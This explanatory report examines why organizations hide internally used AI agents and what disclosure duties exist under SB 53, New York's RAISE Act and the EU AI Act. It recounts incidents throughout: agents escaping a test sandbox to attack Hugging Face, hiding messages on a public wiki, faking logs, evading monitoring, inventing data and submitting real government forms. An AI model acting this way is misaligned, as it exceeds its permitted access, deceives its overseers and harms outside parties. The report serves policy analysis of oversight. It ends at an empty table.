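# Incentives for organizations to disclose the AI agents they use internally

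## What counts as a hidden AI agent, and why hide one?

An AI agent is a software system, usually built on a large language model, that carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision. It may write and run code, send emails, fill in forms or direct other agents. An *internally deployed agent* works inside the organization that built or bought it, whether or not it is also sold to others. Regulators and the public know little about many of these agents, and sometimes an organization's own managers do not know that one is running. To uncover hidden conduct in areas such as price-fixing, pollution and tax, governments have offered lower penalties for self-reporting, temporary amnesties, and legal protection for internal audits. Similar offers might bring hidden agents into the open, or they might mainly produce disclosures that reveal little, depending on who is hiding what and why.

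A case from 2026 shows how an agent can enter a firm through one employee. In June 2025, the startup Context.ai released an "AI Office Suite" whose AI agents built documents and spreadsheets and, if the user agreed, acted in the user's other applications. Vercel, which hosts websites and web applications, was not a Context.ai customer, but at least one of its employees signed up with a work account and granted "Allow All" permissions, according to Context.ai's *Security Update* (2026). CX Today's *Vercel Customer Data Breach Highlights CX Risks of “Shadow AI” Tools* explains that these permissions would let agents write emails or create documents on the user's behalf. An intruder then broke into Context.ai's systems and probably stole the digital tokens that carried the permissions. According to Vercel's bulletin (2026), the attacker took over the employee's Google Workspace account, moved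 from there into Vercel's internal systems, and decrypted stored settings belonging to a limited number of customers.

Neither company said in its statement whether the employee had broken a rule, and Context.ai noted that Vercel's own configuration appeared to allow the grant. An *unsanctioned agent* is one that runs without the approval that the organization's rules or the law require. This agent was unsanctioned only if Vercel had a rule requiring approval.

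The other case is an unreleased system that Anthropic, a leading AI developer, called Model 2 in a risk report published in August 2026. Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) that Anthropic's staff used the model "heavily" for coding, agentic work and data generation, and that the company had no plans to release it. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) called Model 2 "the world's likely best model" and counted its existence among the revelations in Anthropic's report.

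### Who hides what from whom

An agent can be hidden from the firm, when an employee connects it without telling anyone, or from regulators, customers and the public, when the firm keeps quiet about it. Even an agent that passes every check its developer has can be unknown to everyone outside. People inside Anthropic knew about Model 2, for example, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has a section on the company's review of models before internal deployment and a long appendix on how it monitors their use. A firm also cannot tell a regulator about agents that its employees have hidden from it.

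In either relationship, someone can hide that the agent exists, what it is allowed to do, or what it has done. An IT department might know that staff use an AI document tool but not that one account has given it access to everything. It is even harder for outsiders to learn what the agent has done, because the record is in the organization's own logs.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) shows that a company can disclose its agents' actions more fully to some audiences than to others. Anthropic reported that its Claude models had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, bypassed a token or fee requirement for some data, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on a web tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic notified those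 agencies and briefed the White House, but it withheld the organizations' names from the public, at their request and to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems.

### Why disclosure matters

Much of the concern about labs comes from the access their internal agents have. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) defines internally deployed models by their "privileged tasks": AI research, generating training data, evaluating other models, safety research, and maintaining the lab's core infrastructure. Earlier authors had counted only models available exclusively to the developer. Charnock and colleagues chose the wider definition because a model that customers can also buy may do safety-critical work inside the lab. If a model with this access pursued goals its developers did not intend, or if an attacker compromised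 it, it could distort safety research, plant weaknesses in code or corrupt its successors' training data.

Ordinary review is poorly suited to agents that can call on other AI systems, change the code those systems depend on and start training runs that alter later models. No single review checkpoint captures the combined risk of these actions, according to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026). For example, someone who reads each code change may never look at the training run that the agent launched with it.

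Labs catch some misbehaviour themselves. Anthropic wrote that internal monitoring of its model Mythos 5.1 had found rare cases of the model working around safety classifiers, and very rare cases of it launching subordinate agents with permission checks switched off. These occurred in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions (single outputs of the model). That figure doesn't cover unmonitored activity. Mowshowitz highlighted an "instance of unmonitored unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources" from the August report.

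Outsiders can test a product once it is on sale, but for an internal agent they depend on what the developer gives them. When staff of the evaluation group METR assessed part of Anthropic's August report, they worked solely from the report, and Anthropic had the right to veto publication (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). Anthropic redacted nothing and METR changed none of its conclusions, but the reviewers did not see the agents at work. Closer access can reveal more. Charnock and colleagues cite David Rein, a METR researcher who spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring internal agents and found several new vulnerabilities.

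### What a useful disclosure would contain

Charnock and colleagues sort the information a developer should disclose into four categories and explain why a developer might prefer to withhold each kind.

| Category | What the developer would state | Reason to hold back |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | How internal models relate to public ones and where they are ahead; scores on tests of AI research work; the share of internal computing they use | Reveals research strategy; may push rivals to speed up |
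| Usage | Which tasks the models do; whether they run unsteered for seconds, minutes, hours or days; how much of the change to training pipelines a human expert reviews | Reveals workflows; thin oversight may draw scrutiny |
| Safety mitigations | Monitoring, logging and human approval; how the developer has tried to defeat its own safeguards; results of misalignment tests | May show attackers where the safeguards are weak |
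| Governance | Prohibited uses; who has access; which behaviours the developer watches for and how it would respond; how it updates its rules | May expose poor internal processes |

They would prioritise four questions if a developer will answer only a few: which worrying behaviours it monitors and how it plans to respond, how far its internal models are ahead of its public ones, what safeguards are in place, and what proportion of changes to the training pipeline a human expert reviews. They propose a new report every 90 days, or sooner if internal use changes significantly. The public would get a summary, and regulators and trusted evaluators would see the sensitive details.

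The framework covers an agent's existence and permissions better than its past actions. None of its fifteen sample questions is directly about what has gone wrong. Charnock and colleagues mention recent incidents only in the accompanying discussion, as information that would help outsiders judge how often risks materialize. A lab could answer every question without disclosing a break-in by one of its agents, unless an incident-reporting law applied.

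The answers are also hard to check. Charnock and colleagues concede that a developer could understate its risks where no outside party has access to the models. But they think the incentive to mislead is weak, because published safety frameworks give regulators a written record to hold against the company later. That record deters a company only if the understated risks can be discovered some other way.

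An employee's declaration to a firm can be far shorter. In the Vercel case, a security team could have learned most of what it needed from the application's name, the account it was connected to and the words "Allow All".

### Motives for hiding

The most obvious motive for hiding an agent is to avoid penalties. An employee may fear discipline, and a firm may fear a fine or an order to stop using the agent. Both should consider the *expected penalty*, which is the penalty multiplied by the probability of being caught. That probability is small when nobody is looking. A firm raises it by telling a regulator that its agents run for long stretches with little human oversight, because this invites a closer look.

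A related reason to hide an agent is fear of new rules. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) argues in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* that labs may come to keep their best models internal because each release that threatens more jobs could provoke the government or the public. Patel is writing about releasing models, which also requires safeguards against misuse, secure deployments with cloud partners and extra training for general use. A lab that only discloses a model, as Anthropic did with Model 2, avoids most of that work but not the public reaction.

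An organization may also hide an agent for fear of lawsuits, because a regulator that waives its own fine cannot stop a customer from suing. Legal fees and damages are part of *collateral liability*, the harmful consequences of disclosure that the lenient regulator does not control. It also includes investigations by other regulators and lost customers. A lab that announces that its agents entered another company's systems may give that company evidence for a lawsuit.

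Firms also have more respectable reasons for silence, such as protecting trade secrets and security. Rivals could learn of a new training run well before release from a report on computing use, and attackers could use a detailed account of monitoring to evade it. Outsiders will find it hard to tell when firms are using these reasons as excuses.

Organizations and employees may also hide an agent to avoid losing a valuable tool. Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's coding agent Codex, wrote in September 2026 that the company's Astra model had been "probably our biggest competitive advantage" before its general release and had brought some plans forward by about six months. Liberty (2026), who quotes the remark in the newsletter *Living One Model Ahead*, adds that by mid-August OpenAI's research organization was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. A lab in that position has much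 to lose from restrictions on internal use, and such restrictions are under discussion. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has suggested a waiting period, initially of perhaps 60 to 90 days, before a lab may use a new model to help build a more capable one. Patel would require the lab to offer the model to the public throughout that period. On a smaller scale, an employee who discloses an agent risks having the IT department switch off a tool that saves hours of work.

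Concern for its reputation can lead a firm to hide an agent, and can also discourage it from looking for problems. Charnock and colleagues warn that pressure to publish may lead developers to avoid examining their own practices too closely, so that they have no bad findings to disclose.

Many firms are unintentionally ignorant of agents on their own systems. In a survey that the Cloud Security Alliance cites in *The Shadow AI Agent Problem in Enterprise Environments*, 82% had discovered within the past year at least one agent or automated workflow that their security or IT staff had not known about. IT Brief New Zealand reported that connections of the kind the Vercel employee made often persist long after setup and stay largely invisible to central security teams. AI labs can also be unaware of what their agents have done. In July 2026, Anthropic reviewed its own test transcripts after OpenAI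 disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and attacked the platform Hugging Face, which had announced the intrusion days earlier, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) recount in *AISN #78*. Anthropic reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to the systems of three organizations. It could not have disclosed these incidents before the review because it had not noticed them.

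### The instruments and the motives they address

*Self-reporting* means telling an authority about one's own violation or incident before the authority finds it. By itself, it does little to weaken any motive for hiding, though telling the story first may help the firm's reputation. Lawmakers use the other instruments to make self-reporting less damaging to the firm.

*Leniency* is a promise to reduce or waive the penalty for those who self-report. It addresses the fear of penalties but does not change collateral liability. An *amnesty window* is a limited period in which people or firms can declare past violations for a reduced penalty or none. It addresses the same fear among those already in breach, and the deadline gives them a reason to act now. A firm can offer both to its own employees because it is the authority in that relationship.

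Two further instruments deal with firms that prefer not to audit themselves. *Audit privilege* keeps an organization's internal audit findings from being used as evidence against it. It addresses the fear of lawsuits and prosecution, and so the ignorance of firms that avoid auditing because of that fear. But the firm doesn't have to tell anyone what it found, so outsiders may learn nothing from the audit. *Audit immunity* waives penalties for violations only if the firm finds them in an internal audit, discloses them, and corrects them. It addresses both ignorance and the fear of penalties.

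A *safe harbor* is a legal protection that applies only if stated conditions are met. Lawmakers can draft safe harbors to address different motives for hiding an agent. For example, a safe harbor might block private lawsuits over a promptly reported incident or protect trade secrets in a report to a regulator.

Concerns about reputation and losing a useful tool are harder to address this way. Confidential reporting limits public embarrassment, but Charnock and colleagues point out that it cannot stop the regulator from finding a lab's practices inadequate. A firm can let employees keep an agent they have declared once it passes a security check. For AI labs, *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on governing internal deployment, raises the possibility of offering a reward instead of waiving a penalty. The government would give labs access to energy and better security in return for transparency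 about the systems they use internally.

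## What must organizations already disclose about their internal agents?

A regulator's offer of leniency gives a company a reason to disclose an agent only if the company has a duty to report it and risks a penalty for staying silent. As of December 2026, the main reporting duties fall on developers of the largest AI models and cover risk assessments and serious incidents. Other firms are subject mostly to older rules, which usually apply only after data has leaked or investors have lost money.

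### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, made California the first US state to regulate the most powerful AI models. It took effect on January 1, 2026, and covers "frontier developers", meaning anyone who has trained or begun to train a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. A bank that runs thousands of agents on a model it bought has no duties under SB 53, because it did not train the model.

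Large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of "catastrophic risk" from their internal use of frontier models. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only cases where the model helps someone make a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades control. Developers must send summaries every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule, and they largely decide how thorough their assessments are. They must also publish a safety framework that describes how they manage risks from internal use.

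SB 53 requires a developer to publish a report on each new model it deploys, but not a list of agents. The law defines deployment as making the model available to a third party, so a model like Anthropic's Model 2 needs no report while only the company's own staff use it.

Every frontier developer, large or not, must report a *critical safety incident* to OES within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. SB 53 defines four kinds of critical safety incident:

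- Someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
- Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
- A frontier model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

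The report must give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident was associated with internal use.

The public sees almost none of this information. Incident reports and internal-use summaries are exempt from California's public records law. The state may share incident reports with the governor, the legislature, the federal government and other state agencies. From 2027, OES must also produce an anonymized, aggregated annual report. An earlier version of the bill would have made internal risk assessments public. According to a California Legislature analysis, late changes replaced public assessments with confidential summaries and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million per violation.

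A $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company just over the revenue threshold. Only large developers face the fine, and only the Attorney General can sue for it. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report incidents, but SB 53 sets no fine for ignoring it, so the state has none to waive.

A large developer violates SB 53 if it fails to file a required document or report, makes a materially false statement about its risks, or departs from its own safety framework. Letting an agent escape is not in itself a violation. Leniency could matter most for departures from the framework, since a lab that reports an escape may also reveal that it departed from its framework. The state might learn of the violation anyway, because SB 53 protects employees who work on these risks if they report a violation to the Attorney General.

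### Why the Hugging Face breach was not reportable

OES official Jonathan Snow said at a legislative hearing on August 10, 2026, that the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's escaped models "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. Arnold and Llerena (2026) had already concluded in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that OpenAI arguably had no duty under the statute to report the breach.

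Most of the definition doesn't apply because nobody was hurt. OpenAI had lost control of its models, but loss of control and theft of weights count only if they cause death or bodily injury. The financial damage was also far below the $1 billion threshold. The remaining category is deception, which counts only if several conditions are all met.

One requirement is that the models used deceptive techniques against OpenAI. When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, public accounts did not show whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. More evidence of deception came in late August, after Snow's statement, when METR reported that the agents had left secret messages for each other and faked parts of their activity logs.

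The deception must also have occurred outside an evaluation designed to elicit it. OpenAI was testing whether its models could hack targets inside a sealed environment, not whether they would deceive the company or attack an outsider. Arnold and Llerena think the breach arguably meets this condition. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that SB 53 expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but the exclusion is narrower than that.

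The hardest condition to satisfy is that the incident "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena think a break-in with limited losses is far from one that kills 50 people. Most improvements in a model's abilities make it somewhat more dangerous, and the law can hardly be meant to cover them all, so it may not be enough to show that models able to attack a company unprompted are more dangerous than anyone had realized. Settling the matter would require details about the test environment, the instructions and the safeguards, the kind of information incident reports are supposed to provide.

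OES told Mission Local that the law was never meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. If OES read the statute correctly, OpenAI did not need to come forward to avoid a fine for non-reporting. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly committee that held the hearing, said it was unclear whether "anyone is actually complying with SB 53". Because the reporting threshold is so high, a lab that has reported nothing may be complying fully.

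### New York's RAISE Act

New York's law is similar but has a shorter deadline. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final text of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026). The act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and will give frontier developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) notes that these reports are exempt from the state's public records law. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026).

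Arnold and Llerena found that California, New York and Illinois, whose law starts in 2027, define a critical safety incident the same way. The Hugging Face breach would therefore raise the same doubts in all three states.

The RAISE Act lets a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services write implementing rules. The office got its first full-time employee in September 2026, according to Spangler's *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (2026). In November it opened a portal where large developers must register by January 1, and the state's Attorney General announced a unit to enforce the act, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Developers must register themselves, but not each agent they run.

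Matias and Zhang (2026) argue in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that thresholds based on computing power cannot account for agents. They would also consider how autonomously a system acts, where it operates and which tools it can use. For example, an agent trained with little computing power but given access to a hospital's records could do serious harm without any of the three state laws applying to its developer or the hospital.

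### The EU's duties and their limits

The EU AI Act has a broader reporting duty and much larger fines. Article 55 applies to developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. These developers must track serious incidents and report them to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine them up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

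An incident is serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to one of these outcomes:

- death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* points out that lawmakers wrote this definition for finished AI systems and did not adapt it when they added rules for the underlying models. "Property" here appears to mean physical objects, so on a literal reading, OpenAI would have had no duty to report the Hugging Face attack, which damaged nothing physical.

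The Commission's guidelines address this problem by counting serious cybersecurity breaches related to the model as serious incidents. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, which OpenAI has signed, does the same. The code gives signatories five days to send an initial report on a serious cybersecurity breach, and fifteen days to send one on serious harm to health, property or the environment, or on a breach of fundamental-rights obligations. Neither the guidelines nor the code binds the courts, but LawAI considers them the most authoritative reading available until a court rules.

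The act mainly covers models that a developer has placed on the EU market, so it may not cover models used only internally. Under the code, signatories should describe how they use a model, including to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. This description goes in the report they prepare for the model's release, so they may not need to describe how they use models they never release.

OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack to the AI Office. The internal model mainly responsible was not intended for release. But agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, and OpenAI released Sol to the public while the incident was under way. LawAI reasons that Sol's involvement brought the incident within the act, and that OpenAI then had to include the internal model in its report. If the internal model had acted alone, the incident might not have triggered the duty to report. OpenAI did not report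 a May 2026 incident in which its agents flooded the software registry RubyGems with packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. LawAI thinks uncertainty about the scope of the duty may be part of the reason.

Cases where agents fill someone else's wiki with their own messages are even harder to classify. Nobody is hurt, and a wiki is not critical infrastructure. Its owner may spend days cleaning up, but suffers no physical damage. Fundamental rights become relevant only if the agents also do something like expose users' personal data.

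The closest category is a cybersecurity breach, but if anyone can edit the wiki, agents do not break through any security control by writing on it. If they do break in, a regulator must still show that the breach was serious and that the guidelines cover attacks by a model as well as attacks on one. LawAI believes the guidelines cover both, because their examples include a model copying its own weights out of a secure environment. A regulator might care most that the agents had found somewhere outside the lab to leave messages, but that alone fits none of the categories.

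### Rules that can reach other firms

An ordinary firm may have to disclose the damage an unsanctioned agent causes. *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) lists the main US rules. All 50 states require companies to notify people when a security breach exposes certain personal information, and some require them to notify regulators too. Publicly traded companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors. The Federal Trade Commission can also pursue a firm that misrepresents the safety of its AI systems. EU data protection law generally gives a firm 72 hours to report a personal data breach to the regulator.

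Suppose an employee's agent emails a customer list to the wrong address. The firm may have to notify the customers, but it can describe the leaked data without saying how many other agents have access to the list. If the agent had permission to read the list but never leaked it, notification rules would usually not require the firm to disclose anything.

The EU AI Act can apply before anything goes wrong, but only to certain uses. Organizations that use "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, must assign someone to oversee them, keep their logs, tell workers about them, and report serious incidents. A manager who has an agent rank applicants without telling the employer could put the employer in breach of these duties, but having an agent draft slides would not. The act set August 2026 as the starting date, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing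 the duties for uses such as hiring until December 2027 at the latest.

None of these rules creates a general register of agents. A firm that finds fifty unsanctioned agents on its network often doesn't have to tell any regulator if none of them has leaked anything.

### Proposals to widen the duties

On August 21, 2026, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had lobbied against the year before. It wanted the law to cover models still in training or evaluation and to require developers to monitor them for serious incidents. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, the company defines such incidents narrowly, as conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information. In *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), Darren Kimura, who runs an AI control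 company, says the extra costs could protect OpenAI from smaller competitors, though the safeguards might also be necessary.

LawAI has proposed a wider definition based on events that a developer can observe, whether or not they cause harm. These events include a model circumventing its developer's controls, an autonomous cyberattack, and the theft of unreleased weights. Developers would also report near misses and anything else they consider important to public safety. LawAI would apply the duty to all of a frontier developer's general-purpose models, because it expects that more efficient algorithms will soon produce models that outperform today's best with fewer than 10^26 training operations. It would also require reasonable procedures for detecting incidents, so that a developer could not avoid reporting them by failing to look.

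The proposals differ most in how they would treat events inside a lab:

| Event | SB 53 today | OpenAI's definition | LawAI's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents break into another company and take confidential data; nobody is hurt | Probably not covered | Covered | Covered |
| A spy steals an unreleased model's weights; nobody is hurt | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |
| An agent switches off its own monitoring inside the lab | Covered only if it used deception and showed increased catastrophic risk | Not covered | Covered |
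| Agents fill a wiki that anyone can edit | Not covered | Not covered | Covered if they circumvented the lab's controls or the lab considers the event important |

California's government has since moved towards a wider definition. On September 18, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend how to make "a range of loss-of-control incidents" reportable (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*). The resulting recommendations include expanded incident reporting, independent testing during training as well as after release, and a state power to order emergency shutdowns (Governor of California, 2026, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*).

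One bill in Congress would require AI companies to report dangerous behaviour, such as attempts to evade human oversight. Senators are also considering a duty to take reasonable steps to prevent harm. In September, Merken and Scarcella described both as proposals, and in November Newsom was still criticizing the federal government for its lack of meaningful oversight.

SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident has not changed. On December 1, Newsom said that four lawmakers had drafted bills based on the state's recommendations, and that he would issue an order the following week so that agencies could prepare for them (Wolffe, 2026, *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI*). The new Legislature takes office on December 7. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra, who would probably decide whether to call a special session on the bills, has promised to put "full incident reporting"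 into law.

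## How have hidden AI agents come to light?

Few of the disclosures so far have resulted from legal duties. In the two best-known cases, a victim and a group of outside researchers went public first, and the company that ran the agents confirmed its part afterwards. Other cases came out because companies searched their own records, and one because a company judged that securities law required an announcement.

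### The Hugging Face breach

On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems earlier that week. Hugging Face did not know whose agent it was. OpenAI confirmed on July 21 that its models were responsible, as Forlini (2026) recounts in *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*.

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers on July 11. A security alert on July 19 led OpenAI's staff to the agents, and the next day the staff connected the activity to the attack Hugging Face had described. Mowshowitz writes in *More On An Internal OpenAI Model Hacking Into HuggingFace* that Hugging Face had reported the hack to the authorities by then, but still gives OpenAI some credit for speaking up quickly once it recognized its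 models.

The alert came from OpenAI's own monitoring, so the company might have found the attack without help. But Hugging Face had already disclosed the attack publicly, so OpenAI never had to decide whether to reveal one that nobody else had noticed.

It is hard to say when OpenAI "knew". In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and some forbidden internet access. On July 5, the security team opened an incident because agents had knocked out an internal service, but OpenAI writes that the leaders handling it did not know about the message board or understand what the communication between agents meant. Nobody understood the full situation until July 20. A reporting period that runs from discovery, like California's 15 days, would start on very different dates depending on whose knowledge counts.

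OpenAI estimates that its current system for monitoring models' written reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. The company already monitored much of its other internal work this way, but not the evaluations in which the attack began. The estimate is probably too favorable, because OpenAI improved the monitor using what it learned from this incident.

The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1604*, which collects reports on the breach, includes a New York Times article reporting that two employees had emailed top executives months earlier to warn them about the company's security, and that the executives ignored them.

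The extent of the attack also emerged in stages, partly through people outside OpenAI. On July 28, Reuters quoted an executive who said the agents had compromised a customer of a second company, Modal Labs. OpenAI published its full technical report on August 26. A month later, researchers at Parse published their own reconstruction of the agents' actions, which OpenAI said was consistent with activity it was already investigating.

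### The German wiki

DseWiki is a German-language wiki for programmers that anyone can edit. It had received only about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). In May 2026, OpenAI's agents began using it as a message board, where they exchanged tips on cheating in tests and hiding their behaviour. The site's moderator started deleting the pages in June.

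Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd and other researchers in a group called Nightingale found the pages in late August while searching the internet for signs of unauthorized agents. They published their findings on September 4. Reuters' *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* (2026), published the same day, put the number of edits by agents at more than 15,000.

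Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that OpenAI officials had learned of the episode weeks earlier and kept it quiet while they dealt with the Hugging Face breach. The researchers could not have established this from the wiki alone. Four people said that others inside the company, including legal advisers, had resisted attempts to investigate such activity more widely. OpenAI denied that its legal team had discouraged an investigation.

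The researchers had circumstantial evidence that OpenAI knew about the agents' activity. Nolan's *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (2026) reports that the activity stopped abruptly after visitors from web addresses tied to OpenAI came to the site. OpenAI confirmed the episode on September 5 but did not say when it had found out. Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (2026) reported that the company did not immediately answer a question about why it had waited.

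OpenAI said it had treated the wiki as a case of misalignment, meaning that an AI system behaves in ways its developers did not intend, and considered it similar to examples it had already shared. The Hugging Face breach had gone through a traditional security response. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* accepts this distinction, because the breach harmed another company's security while the wiki looked to OpenAI like a research finding. On this account, nobody had to decide to conceal anything, because the company had a routine for telling victims about break-ins but none for telling the public about strange behaviour.

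The explanation is less convincing for the period after July. Representatives Pat Ryan and Greg Casar wrote to OpenAI after the Hugging Face breach to ask whether it knew of similar cases, and Ryan said the company refused to answer. An internal label would not explain such a refusal. OpenAI's spokesperson said the wiki activity was unrelated to Hugging Face and would not have belonged in a report on that incident.

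OpenAI also told at least one regulator. On September 7, the European Commission confirmed that it had received an incident report about the wiki, but it would not say when. If the report arrived before September 4, OpenAI had informed a regulator without telling the public. If it arrived later, the researchers may have prompted that disclosure too.

### OpenAI's disclosure framework

In a September 5 statement quoted in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard*, OpenAI wrote that it was "past time for us to define standards" for sharing misalignment incidents. It promised a framework within weeks and published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* on September 16, along with six new incident reports.

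According to Fried and Sabin (2026) in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, any OpenAI employee may flag a suspected case, which the safety and alignment teams then review. OpenAI aims to publish a case within six business days if it is ready for disclosure, or within twelve if it needs a minor investigation. Larger investigations, generally of complex cases involving third parties, take longer. OpenAI may publish an initial notice while it investigates, but security or legal obligations can delay the details. An employee who disagrees with the reviewers' decision not to disclose an incident can appeal to senior leadership.

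The framework could have brought the wiki episode to light earlier, because it favours disclosure even when an incident's significance is uncertain. But an attack on another company, the kind of event outsiders most need to hear about, would probably go on the slowest track. OpenAI also makes every decision itself, and no outsider can tell which cases staff flagged and the company chose not to publish. Kai Chen, a research lead on its alignment team, told Axios that OpenAI was acting voluntarily because the industry had no framework with explicit disclosure standards.

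The first six reports were substantive. In one, a model wrote instructions into its own working summaries, including directions to ignore messages from its developers. OpenAI found 27 such summaries. In another, a model invented earnings data when it could not find the real figures. Agents also uploaded a workbook to public file-hosting services despite instructions to use only local files.

OpenAI said it had observed the six incidents in the previous six months, but Fried and Sabin report that the earliest happened in October 2025. If both are right, OpenAI took at least four months to notice it.

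OpenAI disclosed more cases as it went back through its records. Its running page, *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, still describes the July breach as the most severe activity of this kind it has identified. *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026) reports that by late September the company had notified dozens of third parties and said its review was unfinished. OpenAI was first reviewing cases where its models might have bypassed someone's security controls, made a service unavailable or otherwise harmed a website.

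### Anthropic's reviews

OpenAI's July announcement also prompted other disclosures, including Anthropic's report that Claude had broken into three organizations. ABC News' *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (2026) describes other AI companies coming forward with "their own concerning events" after the breach.

In October, Anthropic disclosed unintended actions, including one of its models filing real visa forms. The model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications across May and August, according to Hoefer (2026) in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*. The government processed none of them, and the State Department said that nobody had compromised its systems.

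Another model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic detected it in late September and told the department in early October. The police complained that Anthropic took roughly two months to detect and report it. Most of that delay came before Anthropic knew about the tip, so better monitoring would have shortened it, but a promise of leniency for prompt confession would have done little.

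The federal government responded within days. The White House's Super Intelligence Force, a new AI task force, said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models, and it put a senior defence official, Emil Michael, in charge of designing the disclosure process. Three federal agencies then published voluntary practices for incidents during training and testing. These cover near misses and significant uninstructed actions by an agent that compromise its operator's controls, even if no one outside the developer is affected. Hoefer thinks the visa forms look a lot like such an incident.

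### A bank's unauthorized AI application

The clearest disclosure by an ordinary employer is CB Financial Services' *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026), a notice to investors from the Pennsylvania bank holding company. Its subsidiary, Community Bank, had learned on May 5 that someone had handled customer information with "an unauthorized artificial intelligence-based software application". The information included names, Social Security numbers and dates of birth. The company decided on May 7 that the incident was material to investors and filed the notice two business days later, on May 11, well within the deadline.

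WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's publication, calls CB Financial's filing the first of its kind to report unauthorized use of an AI tool rather than an outside attack. It presumes that an employee was trying to work more efficiently. CB Financial did not identify the person, name the application or say how many customers were affected. The application may have been a simple chatbot rather than an agent.

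CB Financial had some discretion over whether to tell investors. It judged the incident material because of the volume and sensitivity of the data, although it expected no material effect on its finances and the bank's operations had continued normally. A company that weighed those facts differently might have notified only customers and regulators. CB Financial soon faced the risk of lawsuits, as several plaintiffs' law firms announced that they were investigating.

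### What prompted the disclosures

| Case | Who noticed | When the organization knew | Whom it told | What preceded the public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
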